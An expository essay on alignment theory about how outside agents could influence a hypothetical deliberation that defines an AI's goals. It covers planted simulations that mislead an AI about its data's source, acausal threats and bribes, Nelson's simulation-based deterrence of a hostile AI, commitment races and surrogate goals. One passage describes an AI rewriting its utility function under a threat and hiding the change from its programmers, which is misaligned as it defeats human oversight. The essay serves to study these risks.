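# How outside agents could sway a hypothetical deliberation that defines an AI's goals

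## What a deliberation-based goal is and how outsiders could reach it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Some alignment researchers have proposed defining an AI's goal as whatever a specified hypothetical deliberation would conclude, instead of writing the goal down directly. The deliberation is usually a person or group reflecting under very good conditions for a very long time. A goal defined this way is a deliberation-based target, and the simulated or hypothetical people whose conclusions define it are the deliberators. They may exist only as a mathematical description, since the proposal does not require anyone to run the deliberation.

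The arrangement also gives others a reason to attack the deliberation, because anyone who can change what it concludes, or what the AI takes it to conclude, changes what the AI does on Earth. An outside agent is any agent that wants such a change and is not the AI, one of its makers or one of the deliberators. It might be a civilization in a distant part of the universe or in another possible universe, and the arguments about it do not depend on its ever being able to contact Earth.

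### Why not write the goal down

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explains the motive for such a goal in *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital. A utility function, which gives every possible world a number for how good it is, could probably describe his preferences. But that function is unlikely to be simple to specify, and he does not know it. So he defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. A powerful AI can then choose the action with the highest expected utility, treating the result of the reflection as one more thing it is unsure about.

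Christiano applies the same approach to actions as well as values. He defines the worth of an action as how good he would judge it to be after reflection, so the reflection must also settle how an agent should weigh possible worlds and what it means for an action to cause an outcome. He does not think this is too demanding, because the reflection has to be only as wise as the AI it guides. A consequence that the AI cannot foresee could not have affected its choice anyway.

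Such a goal may also be more robust. In a reply reproduced in *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano advises against specifying values through language or a model of a mind. He would use those weak descriptions only to point at something, with an instruction such as doing whatever people want, and he regards such targets as much less fragile. Approaches of this kind are commonly called indirect normativity. The online forum entry *Indirect normativity* describes them as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

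Philosophers had a related idea about human well-being. The most influential subjective accounts, as Sobel explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, hold that a person's good depends on what she would want if she were idealized in certain ways, such as being informed about her options, rather than on what she actually wants. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith examines a similar view and argues that a person's hypothetical selves cannot tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them. She can withdraw that permission if a hypothetical self turns out strange, but the makers of an AI with a deliberation-based target grant it in advance on the AI's behalf, so interference with the hypothetical self matters much more for the AI.

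### A simulated person and an AI on Earth

Suppose the makers of an AI record detailed data about one person's brain. They then write an exact definition of the AI's goal. In this definition, a simulation of the person sits at a computer with unlimited computing power, thinks for as long as she likes, and then outputs a utility function. Nobody runs the simulation. The AI, which controls real resources on Earth, acts on its best estimate of that function.

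Christiano (2012) worked out a construction much like this one in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. In the forum post *formalizing value extrapolation*, he summarizes it as taking an emulation of a human, putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. The output varies between designs. In Christiano's, the process returns a single number that the AI tries to control, and the simulated person can make that number depend on anything she can define. The difference hardly matters to an outside agent, since the simulated person's decisions determine the AI's aims either way.

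Christiano expects the person deliberating to start by building a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, made of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. She would soon realize that she is hypothetical, and he suspects that in her place he would change his mind about the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals. One commenter on the post worried about chaotic behavior, with early choices about the environment shaping all the later ones. If that is right, a small influence early in the deliberation could have a large effect on the output.

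The AI cannot compute the output directly, because the definition allows computations larger than any physical machine could finish. It has to predict the output the way people predict one another, by reasoning about what sort of person she is and what she would probably conclude. Christiano argues that this could already rule out many outputs. For example, people can be fairly confident that she would not endorse torture, and an AI that reasons as well as they do can reach the same conclusion.

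A commenter tested this argument by imagining a definition that replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled fingerprint of the data, and adds an instruction to search by brute force for the data that match it. Mathematically, the definition still picks out the same person and the same output, but an AI that cannot break the hash learns nothing from it about torture or anything else. Christiano had suggested that an AI in difficulty could borrow the models that humans have of each other, or ask. The commenter doubted that asking would help, because nobody knows how to formalize what "torture" means. The proposal still works as a definition, but the exchange shows that an exact definition does not by itself give the AI a usable estimate of the output. The AI would have to rely on evidence from the world and on assumptions about where that evidence comes from.

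So the AI's behavior depends on both the deliberators' reasoning, which determines the output, and the AI's beliefs about which person, data and process the definition refers to.

### The universal prior

Identification is a guess about what produces the data, and theorists usually model such guesses with the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. It is a probability distribution over all computable hypotheses, each of which is a computer program that generates the observed data and then predicts what comes next. Each additional bit of length roughly halves a program's weight.

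Imagine that only three programs reproduce everything the AI has observed so far, including the file of brain data. The lengths are toy numbers.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a physical world in which the makers recorded a real person | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 8/11, about 73% |
| B: another world, where someone runs a simulation that feeds the AI an identical file | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 2/11, about 18% |
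| C: the same as A, except that the laws of physics change tomorrow | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1/11, about 9% |

If physics works the same way tomorrow, C is ruled out. A and B keep their ratio of four to one, so A rises to 80 percent and B to 20 percent. More data won't change these shares as long as the simulation in B keeps matching A's predictions. Realistic hypotheses would be vastly longer, but only the differences in length affect the shares.

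No machine can compute the universal prior exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will eventually produce the right data or run forever. The prior also depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure program length. Theorists treat it as an idealized picture of a reasoner who prefers simple explanations and rules out nothing computable. Hypotheses like B give outside agents a way to influence predictions, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues more generally that agents living inside some hypotheses can steer them. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one participant also raised doubts about the prior, singling out as "the sketchy part" an AI that draws mathematical inferences from the assumption that its environment is drawn from a universal distribution.

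### Influence without a signal

Influence is acausal when one agent's choice depends on another's because one predicts or models the other, without any signal passing between them. For example, two friends lose each other at a festival when their phones are dead. Each asks where the other would go, and both walk to the main gate. If one of them had been the sort of person who heads for the food stalls, the other would have gone there instead.

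*The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an extreme case of this idea. Two agents who hold perfect copies of each other's brains can each conduct the whole negotiation alone and be confident of reaching the same deal, even though no information passes between them. The festival friends learned each other's habits through ordinary contact, but an outside agent and a simulated deliberator have never met and would have to figure each other out from scratch. In *acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch points out that agents can do this without a full simulation by writing arguments or proofs about each other, which takes less computation and avoids the problem of simulations nested within simulations.

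A deliberation-based goal works only through acausal influence, because the AI changes things on Earth based on a conclusion reached in a simulation that nobody runs. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* described this as a trade in which the AI has power over Earth but cares only about the deliberation's output, while the simulated people control that output and care about Earth. But nothing limits such trades to the two intended parties, so any agent that the deliberator models and takes seriously can also sway her.

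Whether an outside agent would try to influence the deliberation depends on how it makes decisions. Updateless decision theory is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned where it is, counting every copy of itself that follows the policy. The standard example is a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who reads people very well will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him on arrival. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so a hitchhiker who decides afresh at each moment would keep the money. The driver would foresee this and leave her behind. An updateless hitchhiker follows the policy that looked best before she knew whether she would get the ride, so she pays. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* finds the same structure in parental care. Natural selection plays the driver's role, because minds that would not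 care for their children mostly fail to get passed on.

Suppose the driver predicts what the hitchhiker will do by simulating an exact copy of her arriving in town. When she reaches for her wallet, she cannot tell whether she is the copy or the real woman, and her policy determines what both of them do. An outside agent that thinks this way can have a reason to spend resources on something that will never give it anything in return, because other agents' predictions about it depend on the policy it actually follows.

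### Three routes for an outside agent

An outside agent could run copies of the deliberation to learn how it responds. It would first have to guess the definition, for example by simulating civilizations that are likely to write one. If it guessed correctly, its copy would be as faithful as anyone else's, and it could rerun the copy with small changes to see which discoveries and arguments move the deliberator. It could not alter the original directly, because the original takes no input from outside. But the deliberator has an unlimited computer and may well use it to simulate other worlds. An agent that knows where she will look, and how she reacts to what she finds, can arrange its own world to influence her. Because this route targets the deliberator's reasoning, the AI might estimate her output perfectly and still serve the outside agent.

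Threats and bribes can also attack the deliberator's reasoning without changing what she believes about ethics. The outside agent adopts a policy of doing something she would find terrible unless her output favors the agent's aims, or something she would value if it does. A threat is acausal when it works only because she predicts or models the agent, with no signal passing between them. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes such a threat aimed directly at an AI. The AI models an agent that wants only paperclips and concludes that this agent will do something very bad unless the AI rewrites its own utility function to value paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. With a deliberation-based goal, the threat can target the deliberator instead, and if she gives in, the AI pursues the goal she was pressured into choosing.

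Planted simulations leave the deliberator alone and attack the AI's identification of the deliberation. A planted simulation is one that an outside agent makes so that an AI will mistake it, or something in it, for the real thing. In the running case, the agent simulates many AIs that receive the same brain data as the AI on Earth, but in its simulations the data come from a person of its own design. If the AI on Earth concludes that it is probably one of the simulated AIs, it will start estimating what the wrong person would decide. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, makes the point with keystrokes: an AI that cares about the programmers behind the keys it senses has a goal that refers to the causes of its data, and an outside agent can try to supply different causes. The page gives three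 conditions under which the attack should succeed by default:

- The AI reasons about what causes its sense data.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens in its part of the universe and to use logical decision theories, a family to which updateless decision theory belongs.
- Its preferences can change with its beliefs about its environment.

The direct harm in this last route comes from the AI's own model of the outside agent, since nothing the agent does ever reaches Earth. The agent would therefore prefer that the AI expect it to run the simulations without it having to run them. A participant in the page's discussion thought that an AI with a good enough model would recognize this bluff, and that the agent would then actually run the simulations, because simulating an early AI takes very few resources compared with the value of everything that AI might come to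 control.

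## 2007 to 2012: the first statements of the problem

The idea of making an AI doubt which world it is in began as a way to protect people from AI. Rolf Nelson described it in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, calls this the earliest mention he knows of. In 2011, Paul Christiano found a related weakness in attempts to define a person mathematically. In 2012, he published a proposal to define an AI's goals through a hypothetical deliberation, in enough detail for readers to look for the same weakness in it.

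### Nelson's plan to deter a hostile AI

Nelson imagined a rogue AI in the year 2040 whose only goal is to complete a calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson proposed that someone in 2007 could stop it by making a public promise. If people built a friendly AI instead, then around 2050 he would ask it to create the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and run this copy until it was about to decide humanity's fate. He would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish if it spared people.

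A real rogue AI would have read the promise on the internet, and it could not tell whether it was the original or the simulated copy. In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter worked out when the AI should give in. Let *b* be the AI's chance of completing the calculation if it takes the Earth, *g* its chance if it spares the Earth, and *n* the probability that it is not in a simulation. An AI that ignores the threat succeeds with probability *b* × *n*, because it fails if it is the copy, while an AI that gives in succeeds with probability *g*. If taking the Earth would raise its chance from 95 to 99 percent, the AI should give in if it puts the probability that it is the copy above about 4 percent.

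This assumes that the people running the copies punish every copy that ignores the threat. Another commenter objected that a rogue AI could modify itself, before it looked at the outside world, so that it no longer understood such threats. Threatening its copies would then not deter it. But the people running the copies could commit to switching those off too, and an AI that foresaw this might decide to remain able to understand the threats.

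Nelson developed the plan on his blog, in entries from November 2007 to *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). He began with what he called the Open Promise. People would promise that, once they had a friendly AI, they would ask it which promise they should have made in 2007, and then keep that one. That promise could commit no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their future resources. Nobody would need to know its terms in advance or send a hostile AI a specific threat or offer, because the hostile AI could work out the terms by predicting what a friendly AI would pick.

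He also noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004, with humans in place of AIs. In Elga's case, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender because he cannot tell which of the two he is, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender in that position.

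Nelson thought his plan had a small but not negligible chance of working, and he listed many ways it could fail. An AI's makers might program it with the axiom that its world is not a simulation. The AI might have goals that refer only to things outside any simulation, or it might have a policy of ignoring coercion or retaliating against it. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* adds that other simulation arguments might completely overwhelm this one, which would make the AI's behavior hard to predict or influence. For example, several groups of simulators might want different things from the same AI.

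A LessWrong commenter also objected that an AI that wants paperclips might not count simulated paperclips as real ones. It would reason that it should destroy humanity if its world is real, and that nothing it does matters if its world is simulated. Matolcsi avoids this problem by rewarding the AI outside the simulation. In his version, a future civilization simulates many AIs at the moment they take over and gives ten real planets to each one that spares humanity. An AI that spares the Earth loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If it values planets equally, the bargain is worthwhile once the probability that it is in such a simulation exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

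In a planted simulation, the outside agent takes the place of Nelson's friendly civilization, and the AI it wants to influence may be one that its makers built as they intended. Nelson's rogue AI always knows that its goal is the calculation, so doubt about which world it is in can only change how it pursues that goal, and the simulators have to offer or threaten something. An AI with a deliberation-based target has to infer its goal from evidence about the deliberation, so if it doubts which world it is in, it may also doubt whose conclusions it should follow. The outside agent can exploit that doubt without any reward or punishment, so a policy of ignoring coercion does not protect the AI.

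### Defining a person by the simplest program

The makers of an AI must specify a person before they can base its goal on that person's reflection. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) examined attempts to specify humans mathematically. These attempts often rely, explicitly or implicitly, on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

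Suppose researchers put 1,000 questions to a woman and record her answers. They look for the shortest program *p* that gives her recorded answer to every one of them:

*p*(*q*₁) = *a*₁, *p*(*q*₂) = *a*₂, …, *p*(*q*₁₀₀₀) = *a*₁₀₀₀

They then define her answer to any new question *q* as *p*(*q*). They hope *p* will be a compact model of how she thinks.

Christiano argued that the shortest program that gives the woman's answers may be a description of the universe. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, a program can run the laws of physics from the beginning and read her answers off the result. Besides the laws, it needs only a pointer, the part of a hypothesis that gives the location of the data in the world it describes. Suppose the laws take 10,000 bits and the pointer takes 1,000. The program would then be far shorter than a separate model of the woman's mind, which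 might take billions of bits because it has to spell out the memories and habits that the laws of physics generate along with everything else.

It would fit the record perfectly, but the researchers would have learned nothing about the woman on her own. They would also have trouble predicting her answer to question 1,001, because a program that reads answers off the history of the world has no obvious way to answer a question that nobody in that history asks her. This is a serious defect for a deliberation-based target, which depends on what she would conclude in a situation she will never be in.

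A program that describes a universe also describes everyone else in it, and some of them may have an interest in the answers of the person deliberating. Christiano considered a case in which a much more powerful agent simulates this person. The agent can run the researchers' experiment itself and learn what she will say, but she cannot predict what the agent will do. If the agent can also alter her surroundings, it controls the results of the experiment without her realizing it.

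In the example, such an agent could leave the first 1,000 answers alone and interfere only with the answer to question 1,001. It can run the whole experiment in advance, so it can find out which question the researchers will care about. A program that describes the agent's simulation would fit the first 1,000 answers exactly as well as one that describes the real world, so under the researchers' rule the choice between the two programs would depend only on their length. Much of the work from 2016 to 2021 concerned this comparison.

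Christiano's last hazard involves timeless decision theory, a forerunner of updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses as if its decision determined the output of its reasoning wherever anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. Such an agent may realize that others are trying to work out how it behaves, and may shape its output to influence them. People do something similar when they answer a survey strategically, knowing that the results will set a policy. Unlike survey respondents, the agent doesn't have to be asked anything. It only has to guess that someone, somewhere, will base an important decision on what it does.

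Christiano thought that a different measure of complexity, or a more specific model of computation, might solve some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them. For example, the researchers could penalize programs that take a long time to run. This would count heavily against simulating a universe to obtain one woman's answers, but it would not stop a woman from adjusting her answers because she knows how the researchers will use them.

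The argument shows that a definition can go wrong in these ways, but not how likely this is. The likelihood depends on whether powerful simulators exist, whether they care about the experiment, and whether the programs that contain them are short enough to outrank competing programs.

### Where an outsider could enter the 2012 construction

Four months later Christiano published the construction that the running case follows, in which a simulated person with an unlimited computer decides the AI's goal. He presented it as a formal version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he said it was the first precise specification he knew of for a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

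When he introduced the essay on LessWrong, he warned that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but defining them precisely let people state their objections concretely. He also thought it made sense, under the threat of catastrophe, to leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone with more time. In the construction, this is the simulated person, so an outsider who can influence her can influence all the philosophy left to her.

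The definition begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain. Recorded data cannot settle every detail of a brain, so the definition needs a rule for choosing among the models that fit the data. If the rule favors short programs, the hazards from 2011 apply directly. The rule could select a program in which an outside agent simulates the person and interferes with what she does next. The AI would then be correct to follow the outside agent's version of her, because the definition picks out that version, and a more intelligent AI would only follow it more accurately.

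The next part of the definition places the person in a simulated environment with a computer. The makers write this environment themselves, and no outside agent can change it. But the person can run any program she likes, including a simulation of a world where outside agents live. She could do this quite early in her deliberation if she looks for colleagues by simulating worlds like Earth.

Outside agents could also influence the result through the person's output. Her definition of the number that the AI tries to control might rely on a second process that she has designed, or refer to the AI itself. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a definition can include an agent implicitly, through something like the universal prior. The participant meant the AI, but the same is true of outside agents. If her definition relies on the universal prior, it gives some weight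 to hypotheses in which an outside agent is trying to change the number.

Finally, the AI has to estimate the deliberation's output, and an outside agent could interfere with the evidence it uses. Christiano later said a basic concern with the 2012 definition was whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about anything so abstract. He had a lesser concern that the hypothetical people might reach bad conclusions because their circumstances are so unlike those of real people.

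### An AI that suspects a simulator

The part of the LessWrong discussion about this estimate came closest to the later attack. The participant who called part of the AI's reasoning "sketchy" saw two ways it could go wrong.

The AI might not assume that its environment is drawn from a universal distribution, in which simpler worlds are more probable. It seems to need some assumption of this kind even to understand how to build infrastructure. But the participant was not sure that an AI with such a complicated goal would make this assumption, or that it could work out where its goal came from and use that to learn about the goal.

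Alternatively, the AI might make the assumption and take it seriously. It might then conclude that it lives in a simulation and that the simulator may have "perverse motives", in which case it should interpret its observations very differently. In the running example, the AI would then have no reason to expect that the person whose brain data is in its file is anyone its makers would recognize.

This is already the main idea of a planted simulation, but the comment leaves out most of the argument, including why an AI that uses a universal distribution should think it is simulated and what the simulator would gain. The participant expected that a proper formulation of updateless decision theory would avoid both problems, and added that if it did not, researchers would have to deal with them anyway.

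Updateless decision theory helps somewhat, because an updateless AI chooses one policy for all its copies and so does not have to decide before acting whether it is in a simulation. But it still has to work out which results to aim for. If its goal is defined by a person's hypothetical deliberation, it must estimate what that person would conclude, using evidence from a world that a simulator may have made.

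Someone then suggested that the AI could ask the hypothetical person which universal distribution to use. They conceded that this AI probably would not work immediately, but thought it might improve itself in stages. Another participant agreed that the AI could ask, although it was unclear what the distribution should cover or whether probabilities were the right tool. The AI would need some starting principles, which should let the deliberators make fundamental corrections later.

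The suggestion would work well against honest mistakes. If the makers gave the AI a slightly wrong prior, the deliberators could notice and correct it. It would be much weaker against an outside agent, because the AI has to use the original prior to identify the person before it can ask her anything. If that prior has already led it to someone the agent planted, the AI will ask her which prior to use, and she can recommend one that makes her look even more probable.

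### "Take no input"

The best-known defence from the discussion began as a reply to a different problem, that the AI itself might use acausal influence to make the deliberators choose an easily achieved goal. Another participant answered that the AI cannot control the deliberators' program if the program does not respond to it, and called this a reverse AI box problem. An AI box confines an AI so that it cannot influence the people outside, whereas here the people are inside and have to keep the AI out. The program should therefore take no input and output its result blindly, and the deliberators should avoid running the AI, or any other hostile AI, inside it.

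The makers can enforce part of this rule themselves. They can read the definition to confirm that the program takes no input, which prevents outside agents from sending the deliberators messages or tampering with their environment. But they cannot confirm that the deliberators will never run a hostile AI, because that depends on what the deliberators choose to do, perhaps after thousands of years of thought that nobody has observed.

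Christiano replied that once the deliberators were powerful enough, they would of course let the AI in, or define a utility function that invokes it, because that is how they control it. The rule's defender said that the AI is supposed to control the final number but not the people who decide what the number means. Another participant, explaining what Christiano seemed to have in mind, regarded the rule as a safety heuristic that the deliberators might later change or drop. Once they understood enough theory to do so safely, they might want to simulate part of the AI or reason about what it would do under different definitions.

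The deliberators have similar reasons to model outside agents. Their output determines what a powerful AI does with real resources, and the best use of those resources may depend on who else exists and how they would respond. Deliberators who refuse to think about outsiders may therefore make worse choices. They could also come across outsiders by accident. If they simulate an Earth-like world to find colleagues and let it run too long, its inhabitants may build a hostile AI. The deliberators would have to stop the simulation in time or recognize the danger without being influenced by it.

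A ban on running hostile AIs also wouldn't stop outside agents from influencing deliberators who only reason about them in the abstract. To prevent this, the deliberators would have to stop thinking about certain agents altogether, and they would first need a way to identify those agents.

Under the rule, nothing outside can hurry them, so a cautious group could study the dangers for as long as it liked before simulating anything complex. But the definition gives them an unlimited computer at the very start, when they know least about what is safe to run on it. Christiano's condition that they become powerful first is therefore not enough, because they also need to understand the dangers. Whether they wait will depend on the judgment of the person whose brain the makers chose to record.

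Even deliberators who follow the rule perfectly cannot protect the AI from a planted simulation. The AI on Earth takes input, although their program does not. If it settles on the wrong deliberators, the real ones will have no way to find out or object.

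## From 2010 on: threats and offers aimed at the deliberators

Deliberators who take no input can still come under pressure from an outside agent, because they can work out what it would do. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, describes the general mechanism. A powerful agent may be unable to reach some region of the cosmos but control other places that people in that region care about. It can treat those places well or badly depending on how it predicts those people will act. If they take this into account, the agent influences their region without reaching it.

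In the running case, suppose an outside agent wants the AI on Earth to spend some of its resources on paperclips. The agent simulates the deliberator to find out which utility function she outputs. If the function assigns value to paperclips, the agent leaves its own universe as it is. Otherwise it creates a large population there and makes them suffer. When the deliberator uses her unlimited computer to simulate other universes, she finds this agent and learns its plans. She now has a reason to change her output, even though nobody has sent her anything.

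This works only if three things are true. The deliberator must model the agent well enough to know what it wants and what it will do. The agent's conduct must depend on her conclusion, because she gains nothing by conceding to an agent that will hurt those people anyway. And she must care about them, although they live in a universe that the AI on Earth cannot affect. The further her concern extends, the more an outside agent can threaten, and a deliberator who cared only about Earth would be immune to this threat and to a bribe of the same kind.

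People alive today can hardly model such an agent. Someone can imagine an agent that punishes worlds without paperclips as easily as one that punishes worlds with them. She has no idea which is more common, so neither gives her much reason to act. The deliberator can model these agents far better because she can run simple universes one after another, look for civilizations in them and study what they do. She can take as long as she likes under the definition. Bostrom expects a similar change once a civilization builds superintelligence, which could work out what distant agents want much better than humans can.

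### Reaching a deal by proof

The deliberator and the agent could also come to terms through the proofs that Critch prefers to simulations. In *acausal normalcy*, he points to a short result called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that both sides keep a certain deal, and read □*x* as "*x* is provable". Suppose each side follows the rule that it will do its part if it can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. Together, the two rules guarantee line 3 below, and the rest is logic:

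1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true of any statement.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), which follows from line 1 because whatever follows from something provable is also provable.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, which the two rules guarantee.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Both sides keep the deal without either having simulated the other. The derivation works equally well for generous and extortionate deals, but only for parties that already follow the rule. An outside agent therefore cannot use it to force a concession from a deliberator who has not adopted such a rule for that deal.

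### The price of giving in

Forum users argued about threats of this kind well before anyone connected them with deliberation-based targets. In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it and failed to help create it, since the prospect of punishment could motivate them to help. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, deleted the post, and the scenario became known as Roko's basilisk. Unlike the ordinary people it supposedly threatened, a deliberator could check what a future AI would do, so she has to decide how to respond.

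Suppose a deliberator would lose 1 percent of the value of Earth's future by conceding, and the threatened harm is as bad as losing 5 percent. Let *p* be the probability that the agent carries out the threat if she refuses. Her expected loss from refusing is 5*p* percent, so conceding looks better when *p* is above 20 percent. If *p* is 30 percent, for example, the expected loss is 1.5 percent. This assumes that conceding reliably prevents the harm. If the agent might cause it even after she concedes, with probability *r*, conceding looks better only when *p* exceeds *r* by more than 20 percentage points.

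The outside agent can expect to gain from threatening the deliberator only if *q* × *G* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the probability that she gives in, *G* is what the agent gains if she does, and *C* is what it expects to lose by making the threat, including what it loses by carrying the threat out when she refuses. If *G* is 100 and *C* is 10, the agent needs her to give in more than 10 percent of the time. An agent that can simulate her exactly knows *q*. If it sees that she always refuses, it expects to lose 10 units and gain nothing, so it has no reason to threaten her.

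So the deliberator should compare policies as well as single choices. If her policy is to concede, every agent that learns this has a reason to threaten her. Ten agents that each extract 1 percent would together take about 10 percent, twice the harm that any one of them threatens. If her policy is to refuse, only agents that threaten people who refuse can harm her. Against a single agent that would certainly threaten her if she were known to concede, refusing is the better policy if the agent has less than a 20 percent chance of harming a known refuser. That chance could be tiny even if *p* is close to 1, because an agent that always carries out its threats may still avoid threatening people who refuse.

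An updateless deliberator would choose this way. But the outside agent may be updateless too. It may see that a policy of punishing every refusal, even when punishing harms the agent itself, would benefit it overall if the people it threatens adapt to that policy. Each side would then want its own policy to be the one the other takes as fixed.

### Where refusal fails

*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 forum post by Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses this contest. Kokotajlo traces discussion of the problem back to 2009. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about, and he calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten others whenever they expect it to work, and they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses,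 so the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins.

Two agents in different universes share no clock, so which one moves "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits. An agent moves first if it settles its policy before studying any others, and second if it studies them before settling its policy. The deliberator is likely to move second, since the purpose of her long reflection is to learn before she decides. If she discovers an agent that already punishes every refusal, her refusal comes too late to change that agent's policy, and she loses the full 5 percent by refusing.

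She could try to commit early instead, but early commitments are dangerous because they haven't been thought through. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies severely and only later discover that they define bullying differently. One thinks the fair outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

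Suppose each AI could gain up to 10 units. The second can have all 10 as long as the first takes no more than 5, and each unit the first takes beyond 5 leaves 2 fewer for the second. The Nash solution gives them 5 and 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 each. If the first AI insists on 6.7 and the second on 10, they cannot both have what they consider fair, and each has committed to punish the other for asking too much.

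One objection is that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo replies that waiting to become wiser is risky because other agents may commit in the meantime. A second objection is that an AI that falls for the argument to commit at once would fall for many other bad arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not rely on it. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, although by September 2020 he considered the problem one of the most important to think about. His argument shows that such agents could make incompatible commitments, but he gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

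*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, published in April 2025, was more optimistic. It first argued that an agent could easily resist acausal influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within four days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and gave up that explanation, but kept a narrower hope that the proposed solution could stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating to disaster. The original advice would have suited deliberators who follow the "take no input" rule, but they would still have to choose a good commitment while knowing almost nothing about the agents it concerns.

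Refusal also fails if the outside agent predicts badly. It may rely on a rough model of the deliberator, mistake her for someone who concedes, and carry out the threat when she refuses. Suppose this happens with 5 percent of the agents that model her. She then loses an average of 0.25 percent per agent that models her if her policy is to refuse, compared with 1 percent if she always concedes. Refusal is still better, but it no longer avoids all losses, and if hundreds of agents model her, the losses could become enormous under either policy.

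The deliberators are also human, at least at the start. A human can resolve never to give in, then give in anyway when she sees what the agent will do to millions of people. An agent that simulates her will notice this and can choose the threat that breaks her resolve. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. A simulated person, unlike him, can write a program that refuses for her and let it determine the output. But the program would need to distinguish a concession from an honest change of mind, and she would have to write it before she knew much about either. Even firm refusal cannot correct false beliefs that an outside agent has already given her.

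### A harmless thing to threaten

Some researchers have looked for ways to make threats less destructive even when refusal fails. One method gives an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal adopted so that others will threaten it instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the method in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

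Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of a woman who fears death threats. She makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across ever exists. An extortionist who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make such a sphere. She may still hand over her money, but if she refuses, the extortionist makes the sphere instead of killing her.

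In the earlier example, suppose the deliberator gives in to half of all threats and outside agents carry out the other half. She loses 1 percent when she gives in and 5 percent when she refuses, an average of 3 percent. A perfect surrogate goal would reduce this average to 0.5 percent, because refusing would no longer cause any real harm, though she would still lose 1 percent each time she gave in.

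For the method to work, the extortionist must believe that she cares about the sphere, and making it should be about as costly and as effective as the original threat. Baumann calls this being neutral toward the threatener. If the new goal made extortion less profitable, extortionists might punish people for adopting it by harming what those people originally cared about. There would be more extortion if the goal made it more profitable. Neutrality is difficult even on Earth, where the price of platinum depends on mining technology. A deliberator would need a surrogate that suits agents in universes whose physics may differ from that of her own. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that usually neither side knows exactly how attractive the different threats are.

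A person probably cannot decide to dread platinum spheres as much as death, and Baumann thinks the method is more realistic for AI systems. The deliberator could write a surrogate goal into the utility function she outputs, which might protect the AI on Earth from later threats. The goal would not protect the deliberator, because she faces threats before she produces any output. She also knows why she added it, so an outside agent that simulates her may find that she ignores threats against the surrogate goal and go back to threatening to harm people.

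Baumann also considers an indirect version that resembles a deliberation-based target. An agent could say that its surrogate goal is whichever one it would choose if it could work out all the details. But nobody can threaten a goal without knowing what it is. An outside agent able to predict an entire deliberation might also work out this goal, so the indirect version may suit the deliberators better than it suits most potential victims of extortion.

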